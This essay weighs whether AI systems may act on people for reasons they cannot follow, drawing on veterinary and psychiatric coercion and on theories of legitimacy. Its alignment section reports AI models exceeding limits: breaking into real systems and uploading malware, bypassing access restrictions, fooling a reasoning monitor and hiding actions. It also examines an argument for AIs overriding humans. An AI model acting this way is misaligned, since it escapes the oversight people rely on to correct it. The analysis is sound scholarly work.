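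Cooperative care gives an animal a way to refuse without struggling. For example, a trainer may reward a dog for resting its chin on a towel. Once the dog does this reliably, the trainer reaches towards its ear, then touches the ear, and later lifts the flap, giving a reward at each stage. The trainer stops whenever the dog raises its head, so the dog learns that it can start the procedure by putting its chin down and stop it by lifting its chin. In the trainer Chirag Patel's similar "bucket game", the dog looks at a pot of treats when it is ready and looks away when it wants a break.

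Johnson argues that assent requires some understanding of what is coming. A dog trained in this way may meet that requirement, because it has practised the procedure many times and knows roughly what the trainer will do next. But it might put its chin down just because it wants the food. Even if it is assenting, it is agreeing only to the handling, since it knows nothing about the infection in its ear.

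The training also takes time. A cat with a blocked urethra can die within days, so the vet cannot spend weeks teaching it to cooperate. The vet also should not invite the cat to use a signal it has learned and then ignore the answer, because the cat may stop trusting the signal. Sedation would usually be better in an emergency. But the owner can prepare the animal in advance for nail trimming, ear drops and many blood tests, which makes routine force harder to justify.

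### The harm that force can do

Treatment can itself harm a patient who doesn't understand it. Dorothea Döring and colleagues reported in 2009 that 106 of 135 dogs (79%) at a veterinary practice were fearful on the examination table. Owners had to drag or carry 18 of the dogs inside. Fear can raise an animal's heart rate and blood pressure, which makes the examination less reliable, and an owner who dreads the visit may delay the next one.

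One badly managed procedure may make later ones harder for a child. In 1998 Steven Weisman and colleagues followed 21 children with cancer who had received either a strong painkiller or a placebo in an earlier trial. All of them received the painkiller at later procedures, but among those under eight, the children who had started with the placebo still reported more pain than the others. The study was very small and tested pain relief, not restraint.

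Adults can describe the harm more directly. Shah and Basu summarise a 1995 study in which 51% of committed psychiatric patients and 38% of voluntary patients said that they had been "violated as a person" during their care. Committed patients may have been more ill or already more distrustful, so commitment may not have caused the difference. The figure for voluntary patients is just as worrying, because it suggests that avoiding legal compulsion is not enough to prevent this experience. Nearly a third of the voluntary patients also reported coercive measures.

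A Norwegian survey, *Patient-reported experience measures (PREMs), coercion, and mental health outcomes*, similarly suggests that legal status does not reflect all the pressure on patients. Among inpatients born in Norway, 88% said they had not been admitted against their will, but only 61% called their treatment completely voluntary. Patients born in Africa were more likely to say they had been admitted against their will (43% of 119 patients, compared with 12% of those born in Norway).

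The way staff behave seems to affect how coerced patients feel. In the MacArthur Coercion Study, an American project that Shah and Basu also discuss, both voluntary and involuntary patients felt less coerced if they believed that others were genuinely concerned about them, treated them with respect and let them tell their side of the story. The psychiatrist can still listen to the man in psychosis, even if he never accepts her explanation.

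It is less clear how much coercion affects recovery. Lee and Seo (2021), in *Perceived Coercion of Persons with Mental Illness Living in a Community*, surveyed 185 people in South Korea. Those who felt more coerced had worse relationships with their clinicians (a correlation of −0.23) and were less satisfied with treatment (−0.28). These associations are fairly weak, and a bad relationship may itself make people feel coerced. A Swedish study, *Accumulated coercion and short-term outcome of inpatient psychiatric care*, found no link between coercion and how patients were doing after at most three weeks. But patients' symptoms can improve while they lose trust in the hospital, and that loss of trust may matter more when they next need help.

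### Medicine hidden in food

Forcing help on someone usually distresses them, so it is hard to tell whether people object to the distress or to overriding a refusal. Covert medication avoids the distress but still treats the person without their agreement. If a nurse mixes an antipsychotic into a man's yoghurt, nobody has to hold him down and he feels no fear, because he doesn't know there is anything to refuse.

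Cat owners hide tablets in treats, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs the cat. If the cat's refusal matters only because of the distress behind it, hiding the tablet removes the problem. It is much more troubling when the nurse hides the man's tablet, because he has views about what enters his body and this stops him from acting on them.

Giving medication secretly is not rare. Shah and Basu describe an urban Indian study of patients who would not take their medication. In half the cases, families gave it to them secretly under a psychiatrist's supervision. The researchers defended this on the grounds that it was cheap, had few bad effects, and helped many patients recover enough to take part in treatment voluntarily. It can also prevent a struggle in which a violent patient or the people around him could be injured.

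Shah and Basu weigh these benefits against several dangers. A patient who doesn't know he is taking a drug cannot attribute side effects to it, and may take something else that interacts with it. Doctors will find it hard to arrange blood tests without telling him why. The family may also have motives of their own.

Secrecy makes such problems harder for outsiders to discover. In a Norwegian study of nursing homes published in 2005, Øyvind Kirkevold and Knut Engedal found that staff had recorded covert medication in the patient's notes in only 40% of cases. A patient who knows about an injection can complain or ask a tribunal to review it, but a patient whose drug is hidden in his food cannot challenge it unless someone tells him.

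The man in psychosis believes that the staff are poisoning him. If he finds a tablet in his yoghurt, he will have good evidence that they are drugging his food, and he may stop eating or refuse to believe anything they tell him. An open injection would frighten him more at the time, but he could know what the staff had done and object to it.

Covert medication is easier to defend when a woman with advanced dementia spits out her heart tablets because they taste bitter. She may not object to the drug itself, and crushing the tablets into jam could be kinder than making her swallow them. The man could also agree, while he is well, to hidden medication as a last resort in a future episode. He would then have had a say, though he would have to trust the staff to try everything else first.

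## The view that those affected must be able to check the reasons

Outsiders can rarely challenge medication given secretly, but if the staff record what they did and why, a relative or a tribunal can judge whether they were right. Many political philosophers similarly think that anyone who holds power over people must be able to justify their actions in a way that those people, or others acting for them, can assess, even when the results are good.

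These philosophers mostly write about governments and competent adults, so their arguments also bear on an AI that acts on competent adults for reasons no human could follow.

### Reasons that citizens can share

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asks how a government can be entitled to force its laws on all the citizens of a free country when they disagree about religion and about what makes a life good. He argues that political power is legitimate only when it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. On fundamental questions, officials must offer *public reasons*, which citizens of any faith can follow and weigh.

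Suppose a judge orders a blood transfusion for the child of Jehovah's Witnesses and tells the parents that the child will probably die without it. They may care more about the child's salvation, but they understand the reason, and they can appeal if the doctors have the facts wrong. If the judge said instead that they had misread the Bible, she would be relying on a religious view that they have no reason to share.

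Rost argues that an AI with incomprehensible reasons could not meet Rawls's standard, since people cannot decide whether to accept a reason they cannot follow. The AI might offer a simplified version, but people would then be assessing the simplification rather than the reason the AI acted on.

### Knowing best and being in charge

A patient has good reason to listen to a doctor who knows more than she does. But Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, points out that the doctor's right to treat her comes mainly from her consent, not from the doctor's expertise. Most people have never consented to their government. Estlund asks the expert who would rule them, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls it the expert/boss fallacy to conclude that people should rule because they know best.

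Estlund gives an example in Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan. If knowing best gave people the right to rule, we could settle whether Catholics should rule just by finding out whether Catholicism is true. Most people would reject this, and Estlund thinks the argument is no better when the experts are economists. He holds that expertise can justify political authority only if a wide range of people could accept the claim to expertise, including people whose views are mistaken but not crazy or vicious.

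Estlund still thinks accuracy matters, since otherwise a government could settle everything fairly by tossing a coin. His model is the jury. A jailer should not free a convicted prisoner just because he privately disagrees with the verdict, and within limits this holds even when the jury was wrong. The verdict has this force because trials are fairly good at finding the truth and people with very different views can see that they are. A more accurate method that people could reasonably distrust would not have the same authority.

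Caplan replied, also on Cato Unbound (2006), that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us", and he suspected that Estlund's test was close to a circular defence of democracy. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that the test would rule out every plausible form of government, including democracy. This is a serious problem for Estlund, because some reasonable people doubt that voters choose well.

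An advanced AI raises another difficulty for Estlund, because his argument depends on people being able to dispute who the experts are. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of his work, claims that his argument does not defeat every case for rule by the knowledgeable. If an AI had been right about medicine for decades, and no sensible person doubted it, Estlund would have less reason to object to its authority over medical questions. He could still object if the AI had to choose between longer life and less pain, since people would not agree that anyone was an expert on that.

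### Power that nobody can contest

Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere with you. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may live undisturbed for years, but only because the master chooses not to interfere, and Pettit thinks the slave is unfree the whole time. A tax office interferes with people far more than this master does, but citizens can still avoid domination if they share control over the officials, for example through elections and courts.

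By this standard, even a perfectly benevolent AI would dominate people who had no effective way to contest what it did. Rost adds that the usual remedies for domination by an official, replacing the official or narrowing the powers of the office, would fail here. If the domination comes from the gap in ability between the AI and the people, neither remedy would reduce that gap.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that Pettit asks too much, because nobody can remove every possibility of interference and trying to would be undesirable. He measures freedom by how well people are protected from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. An AI that was very unlikely to wrong anyone could therefore leave people free in Lazar's sense but not in Pettit's. But Lazar thinks that people who do not know how decisions about them are made must assume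 a substantial chance that the process is unreliable, so they would still need some way to check it before they could consider themselves safe.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) when someone can be justified in subjecting her will to another person's. Under his "service conception", an authority is legitimate when it helps people act on reasons they already have.

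Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. The rule does not tell members what is good about obeying it, and a member may not see the point. But she wants the club to run well, and the board is in a better position to judge what that takes. Raz sets two conditions for the board's authority over her:

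- She is likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to her if she follows the board's rules than if she tries to work out each case herself. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
- On this matter, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for herself. Raz calls this the independence condition.

The second condition limits what even a very wise authority may decide. The board may choose where members moor their boats but not whom they marry, even if it would choose well.

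When both conditions hold, the board's rule replaces the reasons the board has already weighed. A member who reopened the question every time she saw a slide would lose the benefit of having a board. Raz's test is therefore the easiest for an incomprehensible authority to pass, since it lets people follow an authority without understanding its reasons, as long as they do better by following it. Rawls, by contrast, wants citizens to be able to follow the reasons, Estlund wants a wide range of people to accept the claim to expertise, and Pettit wants people to be able to contest what the authority does.

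However, people must be able to know that they do better by obeying an authority. Raz says that someone can be an authority only if the fact that the conditions for authority hold "can be known to its subjects". Otherwise, people would obey the right authority only by luck. An AI that asked people to obey it would therefore need a track record they could judge, and they would need some idea of how things would have gone without it.

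Placani doubts that people can usually know this. The member may have good reason to act *as if* the board were legitimate without having good reason to believe that it is. She may also be unable to compare the value of better results with the value of deciding for herself. Viehoff (2016) argues in *Authority and Expertise* that an expert's authority is supposed to correct for the subject's own unreliability, so it is justified only if obeying the expert does not bring back much the same problem. Someone who cannot tell good medical advice from bad may be just as unable to tell which AI gives good advice.

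Raz's theory is also about authorities that tell people what to do. A member can ignore the ban and bring her slide, but a sedated patient cannot ignore a surgeon. Estlund makes a similar distinction. He argues that it can be wrong to refuse consent to an authority, which may then bind people anyway, but he does not extend this to coercion or other invasive acts. If an AI passed Raz's test, people would have a reason to follow its advice, but it would take a further argument to show that the AI may operate on them without asking.

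### Rost's six conditions

Rost tests these theories on an imagined AI that is far more capable than any human institution. In his fairly favourable case, the AI has a limited job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty, and tries to do it. Human institutions keep the legal power to suspend or dissolve the AI, and they must renew its mandate periodically.

He sets six conditions and considers an arrangement inadequate if it fails any one of them. He applies each condition first to a human institution or an existing tool, and then to the AI.

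| Condition | What it requires | Existing example | Rost's verdict on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible basis for its authority | Courts using COMPAS risk scores | Fails, because people cannot follow its reasons |
| Accountability | People can see what it does, question it and penalise it | Central banks | Uncertain, and depends partly on better technology |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators, appointed for at most six months | Uncertain, because nobody has shown how to guarantee it |
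| Non-domination | People can contest what it does | European Commission | Fails, because the gap in ability gives it unchecked power |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' right to object to draft EU laws | Fails, because its mandate would tend to grow |
| Resilience | Government still works if it breaks down | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, because so much would depend on one system |

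Rost thinks better design might solve two of the four failures. Several AI systems could check one another, and an independent body could enforce the limits of the mandate. He expects those limits to be hard to maintain. Legislatures would hand over more decisions because the AI had handled the first ones well, and in a crisis people would want it to act first and ask permission later. He considers the failures of legitimacy and non-domination worse, because Rawls and Pettit assumed that people could understand those who governed them, and he concludes that these two problems need new political theory.

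He also argues that public reasons, accountability and the power to contest, which normally work separately, would fail together, because all three weaken as overseers lose the ability to evaluate what the AI does. If a central bank's minutes are vague, legislators can still press the governor, and if the answers are evasive, politicians can still appoint someone else. With Rost's AI, the overseers could not follow its reasons or judge its answers, so they would not know whether there was anything to punish.

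This is the most useful part of Rost's paper, because it shows why adding more committees might not make anyone safer. But it may overstate how completely the checks would fail. People can switch off a machine they don't understand, provided it cannot stop them, although they would lack a good way to tell when they should.

One might object that Rost's conditions guarantee his result, because he takes them from theories which assume that people can understand their rulers, and then applies them to a ruler that people cannot understand. He replies that the conditions are not rigged, since they give mixed results for existing institutions. But that shows only that they can distinguish between human institutions, not that the AI could have met them. He gives a better reply when he accepts that the fault may lie in the theories and suggests that a different theory might judge authority by outcomes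 alone. He also assumes that an AI this capable would have incomprehensible reasons. That does not always follow, since a reason can be very hard to find but easy to understand once someone has found it.

### Who judges the measures?

A defender of the AI might say that people do not need to follow its reasons if they can see that its decisions turn out well. Rost considers this the strongest case for AI governance, but argues that it leads to a regress:

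1. To trust the AI for its results, people must be able to evaluate those results independently.
2. To evaluate the results, they need measures that capture what they care about.
3. To know whether the measures do this, they must understand how the measures relate to their values.
4. The AI may be the only one that understands this well enough, so people would need the very ability that they lack.

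Suppose a health service judges an AI by how many cancer patients are alive five years after diagnosis. The AI could improve this figure by diagnosing people earlier, even if nobody lived longer. Epidemiologists know about this flaw and can avoid it by using death rates instead. The regress becomes a problem when a measure has a flaw that no epidemiologist could find.

The problem is worse because the AI's decisions may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without them. The AI may also influence the measures people use, just as it could influence their later approval.

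Despite the regress, people can still judge some results. They do not need an expert to tell them whether they are in pain or their child is alive, and on some of these questions they are better judges than any AI. Rost's argument is most convincing when the effects of a decision are delayed, spread across many people, or hard to compare with an alternative. He suggests restricting such an AI to areas where people can assess the outcomes, which fits Raz's demand for a track record. This restriction would rule out, for example, letting the AI decide how to prevent a war, since nobody could check whether the war would otherwise have happened.

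### Understanding the rule but not the decision

The main reply to the demand for reasons is that people already live under many decisions whose reasons they could not follow. Few citizens could explain how a central bank chose this month's interest rate. Perhaps they only need to understand the rule or institution that authorises such decisions. Estlund gives the example of a jury, whose verdict binds people who never heard the evidence.

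Lazar develops this reply for computer systems that governments and companies use to govern people. He argues that power needs more than a good purpose. The people using it must also use it in the right way and have the right to use it. Reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether they do, which he calls the publicity requirement. In one example, a town secretly picks a hundred residents at random to fine people for littering, and keeps no record. The next day, none of them can prove they have any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any.

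The powerful therefore have a duty to explain themselves, and Lazar thinks they owe it mainly to the political community, not just to the person affected. He is not writing about patients, but his view fits medicine well. Even when a patient cannot follow the reasons, a psychiatrist can explain them to a tribunal, and a vet can explain them to a regulator. His view also answers the concern that explanations would help people cheat the system. For example, an army that uses AI can explain its decisions to elected representatives in a secure room without revealing them to the enemy.

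Lazar thinks citizens need to know which rules an AI model applies, what evidence it uses and who authorised it, but not how it works inside. They should also be able to learn whether it would have decided differently if the person had been of another race or some small detail had changed. In Australia, an automated system known as Robodebt sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. It averaged their income over time, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied. Once the rule came out in court, people could see what was wrong without reading any code.

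The reply works best when the rule forbids something that anyone can recognise. If an AI is forbidden to treat a patient who refuses, a nurse can see whether it has broken the rule. "Do what is best for patients" is just as easy to understand, but if the AI judges what is best by reasoning that nobody can follow, nobody can tell whether it has complied. People can therefore set limits for an incomprehensible AI more easily than they can check whether it is pursuing the right aim.

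People also need a reason to trust the institution. They can attend a jury trial, hear the evidence and read the appeal. If they could not follow an AI's reasoning, they would have to rely much more on its results, which leads back to Rost's regress.

Lazar thinks something is lost even when the results are good. He imagines someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and, by luck, does very well. Lazar considers this person less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices but understands why they are right. He thinks a community that relies on processes it cannot understand is also less self-determining. He treats this as a matter of degree, so a community could accept some loss of self-determination for a large enough benefit.

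Lazar allows one important exception in medicine, where most people would prefer a treatment that works better, even if no one knows why, to a weaker one that doctors can explain. But he points out that researchers can test treatments in trials, that patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, and that doctor and patient both want the patient to get well. All three conditions are often missing when governments use AI. If a judge jails a defendant because a program predicts another arrest, nobody will ever learn what the defendant would have done if released. The defendant also can't refuse, as a patient can.

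### Control over government AI

The political theories predict that people will feel they have lost control if they cannot understand or challenge an AI's decisions. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, an online experiment with 1,198 people in Britain. Each participant read three short descriptions of how a government might handle taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some versions human officials did the work, in others an AI did it with clear benefits, and in the rest the AI had the same benefits but also one of three problems. Either its reasoning was opaque (low *assessability*), people could not fully challenge its decisions (low *contestability*), or the government would come to depend on it (*dependency*).

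Participants then rated how far they felt that they and their country were losing control, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| What participants read | Average feeling of lost control |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits only | About 4.5 |
| AI with benefits, but decisions hard to contest | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but reasoning opaque | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but government dependent on it | 5.43 |

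Reading only about the benefits raised participants' trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but they still felt slightly less in control. When participants also read about one of the problems, trust fell below its level for human officials, and between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted the government to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early gains lead governments to use more AI until people notice what they have given up.

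No version of the experiment described human officials whose decisions were hard to understand or challenge, so part of the effect may come from reading about any serious problem in government. The three problems also had almost identical effects, so the experiment gives little reason to think that people mind opacity more than the other two.

The answers also measure how people feel, and people can feel more or less in control than they are. A government could probably make people feel more in control by publishing friendly explanations that left out the real reasons for its decisions. That government would still not meet Lazar's publicity requirement, because its citizens could not find out whether it was using its power properly.

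## The case for letting AI act on reasons people cannot follow

People may dislike losing control to AI and still be better off for it. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), the utilitarian blogger Matthew Adelstein, then a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, argues that humans should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, including some that most humans would oppose. He compares this to two handovers that people already accept: voters let elected representatives decide for them, and each generation leaves the future to the next, whose values it may not share.

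His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AIs could come to have far more virtue, intelligence and speed than humans.
2. If humans stay in charge, they will probably make terrible moral mistakes.
3. Advice from AIs would not prevent the worst of these, because people reject correct advice that departs too far from what they already believe.
4. The best future therefore requires decisions that people would not make themselves.
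5. So people should hand those decisions to AIs that reflect carefully on morality and act on their conclusions.

To support the first step, he points out that evolution shaped humans without regard to morality, while developers can try to build AIs that are compassionate and honest. He thinks he would already prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough for the job. Speed matters because some future threats may develop faster than any person can respond.

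The second step rests mainly on history. Past societies tortured prisoners, oppressed minorities and started needless wars, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. He suggests that people today wrongly ignore the suffering of wild animals. In future they might mistreat digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers), if such minds are possible.

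In the third step, he explains why he wants AIs to decide and not merely advise. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely change their behaviour, so an AI might convince them that wild animals matter without changing what they do. He adds that people tend to correct the errors they least mind correcting, so the errors that remain are the ones they will most resist correcting. He compares a human veto over a much wiser AI to letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves.

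Most of these examples involve reasons that people can follow. Someone who hears the case for helping wild animals and rejects it has made a judgement that the cat and the toddler cannot make. Incomprehensible reasons enter the argument at its first step, because a far more intelligent AI might rely on arguments that no human could check. An AI that overruled people to protect animals or digital minds would not be acting paternalistically, because it would be acting for someone else's good. It would be more like a court that orders a blood transfusion for the child of Jehovah's Witnesses, except that the parents can understand the court's reasons and appeal.

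### Six conditions for a handover

Bentham's Bulldog does not think today's AIs are ready. Before people hand over most critical decisions, he wants AIs to meet six conditions:

- Alignment: there is strong evidence that they are not secretly scheming. They might behave well even when they have an important chance to misbehave, or researchers might identify their motives by studying their inner workings.
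- Philosophical aptitude: they want to find the moral truth, sometimes hold views that people don't, and change their minds when they meet new evidence.
- No lock-in: they do not try to make their present values permanent without a strong reason to think those values are right.
- Coherence: their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, which he says is not yet true of current models.
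- Intelligence: they are clever enough for the decisions they are given, and vastly cleverer than humans before they take over most of them.
- Testing: they have already made good decisions where less is at stake, such as running a company, and have advised humans on bigger ones.

The second condition is especially hard to test. Even a beginner can see whether Carlsen won a chess game, but philosophers cannot mark an AI's answer to a moral question when they disagree about the answer themselves. They can check whether it reasons carefully. He suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. Once people are confident that they are, they could ask the AIs whether their moral conclusions are objectively true. This proposal runs into Rost's regress, because people would have to assess an ability that they lack.

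On Forethought's podcast, he and the interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, discussed training AIs to follow different rules of reasoning and checking whether they reach the same conclusions. Agreement would be some evidence that the conclusions are right, though AIs trained on similar texts could share the same mistakes. Moorhouse doubted that AIs could evaluate their own philosophy as well as the plan requires.

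They also discussed whether people should be able to reverse a handover or should "tie ourselves to the mast". In the essay he favours making an early handover reversible through a legal procedure similar to a constitutional convention. But this would work only if the AIs chose to obey the procedure or people could still force them to.

### The step that needs moral facts

The argument changes considerably if there are no moral facts, meaning truths about right and wrong that hold whatever anyone thinks. Bentham's Bulldog describes three possible futures. In the best, AIs act on the right moral values. In the second, they act on a compromise between reasonable moral views. In the third, which he expects if humans stay in charge, no moral view guides what happens. He guesses that the second has less than 10% of the value of the first, and the third less than 10% of the value of the second,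 so a future run by humans would have less than 1% of the value of the best one.

He thinks so much is at stake because moral theories can disagree enormously about the same world. One theory, totalism, judges a population by adding up everyone's welfare. A critical-level theory first subtracts a fixed amount, *c*, from each person's welfare, so a life adds value only if it is good enough:

totalism: value = sum of *w*

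critical-level theory: value = sum of (*w* − *c*)

Suppose *c* is 10. A world of one billion people with a welfare of 100 each scores 100 billion under totalism and 90 billion under the critical-level theory. A world of 100 billion people with a welfare of 2 each scores 200 billion under totalism and minus 800 billion under the critical-level theory. If totalism were true, an AI should choose the second world. He expects most people would refuse to create it even if they learned they ought to.

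The third step of his argument therefore depends on moral facts, at least as he first presents it. If neither theory is true, people who refuse to create the second world are not rejecting correct advice. He would also have to give up the best of the three futures, and with it most of the value he hopes to gain. The first two steps are less affected, because people can recognise honesty as a virtue and torture as a mistake by standards they already hold.

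If there are no moral facts, his fallback is that AIs should decide as though they were a parliament of the views humans would hold after ideal reflection. If half of humans would become totalists, for example, totalists would have half the seats. "Correct" advice would then mean advice that people would accept after this reflection. This is close to coherent extrapolated volition and has the same difficulty, that someone must decide what counts as ideal reflection. The AI would also need to know a great deal about what people value. A commenter on Forethought's site who voted for Brexit wrote that people keep explaining the reasons for that vote and always get them wrong.

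### If the truth turns out to be strange

Even if there are moral facts, people may not care about them. An environmentalist might want to save a forest whether or not some other use of the land is objectively better. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people have reason to do what they would want if they knew more. Someone about to drink poison has a reason to stop, even if they don't know it is poison.

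The drinker already wants to stay alive, and learning about the poison only tells them how, whereas moral reflection might change what the environmentalist wants. This difference weakens the comparison. A defender can answer that a moral truth is, by definition, something people ought to care about. But this would show only that the environmentalist has a reason to give up the forest. An AI would need a further justification for taking it.

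He also argues that human values will eventually change beyond recognition anyway. The only way to stop this would be to make today's values permanent, which he compares to the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on every later society. He would rather have careful reflection guide the change than leave it to whichever values spread most easily.

His most practical suggestion is a deal in which humans keep control of the solar system and AIs decide how to use the rest of the universe. People could then refuse strange advice about their own lives, and the AIs could still do most of the good he hopes for. But the deal would do little for wild animals on Earth, and he accepts that it could leave serious moral errors uncorrected in the solar system.

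### Losing the vote

If AIs made most decisions, humans would lose much of their say in how they are governed. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if digital minds are conscious and vastly outnumber humans, denying them the vote would exclude far more beings, while granting it would transfer power to them by ordinary democratic means. This argument depends on whether computers can be conscious and how many digital minds will exist.

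He also suspects that voting matters only because it leads to better decisions. He points out that few people object that children cannot vote, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must help choose which treatments researchers develop. Neither example supports this much, because children get the vote when they grow up and almost everyone agrees on what cancer treatment is for. Estlund was asking what makes the expert boss when people disagree about the goal itself.

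Finally, he argues that the benefits of a handover are large enough to outweigh humans' loss of a say. He estimates that it could benefit at least billions of beings for every human who lost a say. Someone who thinks that helping others is enough to justify acting on them may find this decisive. But anyone who thinks the stranger in the waiting room has no right to inject Jaylen, however much it would help him, already denies that a large benefit confers authority, though they might still allow an exception when so much is at stake.

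### Capture by whoever controls the AI

Whoever trains an AI can change its values, and no one has that much control over a human official. A company or government could build an AI with good values, encourage people to hand it power, and then retrain it. If digital minds could vote, the company or government could also create huge numbers of them to vote in its interests. A reader raised both dangers on Forethought's site. The author answered that AIs controlled by corporations or states would presumably not be virtuous, and that he supports handing power only to virtuous ones. This misses the reader's point, because an AI that is virtuous when it takes power may not stay that way, and none of the six conditions covers who may retrain it.

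He gives better answers in the essay. Countries could build the AI together. Alternatively, governments could require the leading models from several companies to agree on a plan before acting on it, while human and AI investigators watched for collusion. A single rewritten model could then obstruct the others but could not impose its own plan. This safeguard would fail if one group gained control of several models.

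### How reliably current models are aligned

Bentham's Bulldog agrees that people should not hand over power until they have solved alignment, unless the alternative is worse. Research and incidents from late 2026 suggest that they are still some way from solving it.

In September, Anthropic published its investigation of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept saying its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, it usually carried on, and stopped only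 when the evidence was unambiguous.

The investigators blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, and found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or were trying to evade oversight. The incidents expose a gap in the first of the six conditions, since an AI can do serious harm without scheming. The company's tests before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

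A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some cases involved American government websites, and the company judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

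One cause of these failures may be that good behaviour learned in one setting does not always carry over to another. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI researchers trained one version of a model on documents meant to make it more aligned and another on documents meant to make it less aligned. The two versions scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests. These are early results from one model, and the researchers still hope that other versions of the method will work better.

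A handover would require this kind of training to generalise much further. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares training a chatbot and hoping it will run the world well to teaching a network to recognise ordinary forks and then showing it a wooden one with two tines, lit from an unfamiliar angle. Having the AI run a company first, as the sixth condition suggests, would make the leap smaller, but running a company rarely involves decisions that determine the fate of a civilisation.

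Anthropic found that two newer Claude models took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5 itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on larger models and on tests that the agents had not trained for. They beat methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems, while the September incidents resulted partly from a failure to anticipate what needed measuring.

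An AI that is good at moral reasoning may be harder to judge. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports simulations in which models from several companies acted on ethical objections to their instructions. Most did so openly, but one model often hid what it had done. The researchers were searching for failures, so the results do not show how common this is in ordinary use. But Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that sometimes hold moral views people don't. When such an AI defies an instruction, its developers will have to work out whether it has noticed something they missed or is misaligned.

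This weakens his remark that AIs are already "nicer, friendlier, and more reflective than people", because a model that gives thoughtful answers in conversation may still act recklessly when it works alone. It does not refute his argument, since he never claimed that current models meet his conditions. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) had a similarly high opinion of the models of the time. He would probably have picked what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what an average human would want, but he was still very worried about later systems.

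Later models may be better aligned, but people may also find it harder to tell whether they are. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for overseers to read. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on safety research, warns that even optimists expect many current methods to fail once humans cannot recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out. It adds that nobody knows when this will happen, and that the methods may all fail at around the same time.

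Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful. He expects that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. But an AI with slightly mistaken values might keep humans safe and comfortable for centuries while mistreating digital minds, and the humans could not tell from their own survival that anything was wrong.

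## The case for a human veto over such actions

People who cannot tell whether an AI is aligned can at least insist on being able to stop it. On this view, an AI should do nothing to people that they cannot stop, however good its reasons. They would hold a veto over its actions, like the one the UN Committee wants disabled people to have over psychiatric treatment.

In an October address at the Vatican, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) came close to this view when he said that people must never delegate certain decisions. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, quotes him in English as saying that decisions affecting human life, freedom and the use of force must remain subject to "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". The Pope prefers a reliable system to an extremely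 powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control. He also encouraged governments to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. In August, the heads of the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross had warned that the world was close to letting machines target humans autonomously, which they called a "moral red line".

Anthropic takes a more limited position. Its summary of the constitution it wrote for Claude puts first the requirement that current models not undermine appropriate human oversight "during the current phase of development". *Being Broadly Safe*, a chapter of the constitution, explains that Claude may disagree with people who have the proper authority but should not undermine them when they tell it to stop. This does not require blind obedience. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) traces most foreseeable cases of unsafe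 AI to models that have harmful values, know too little, or lack the wisdom to act well on what they know.

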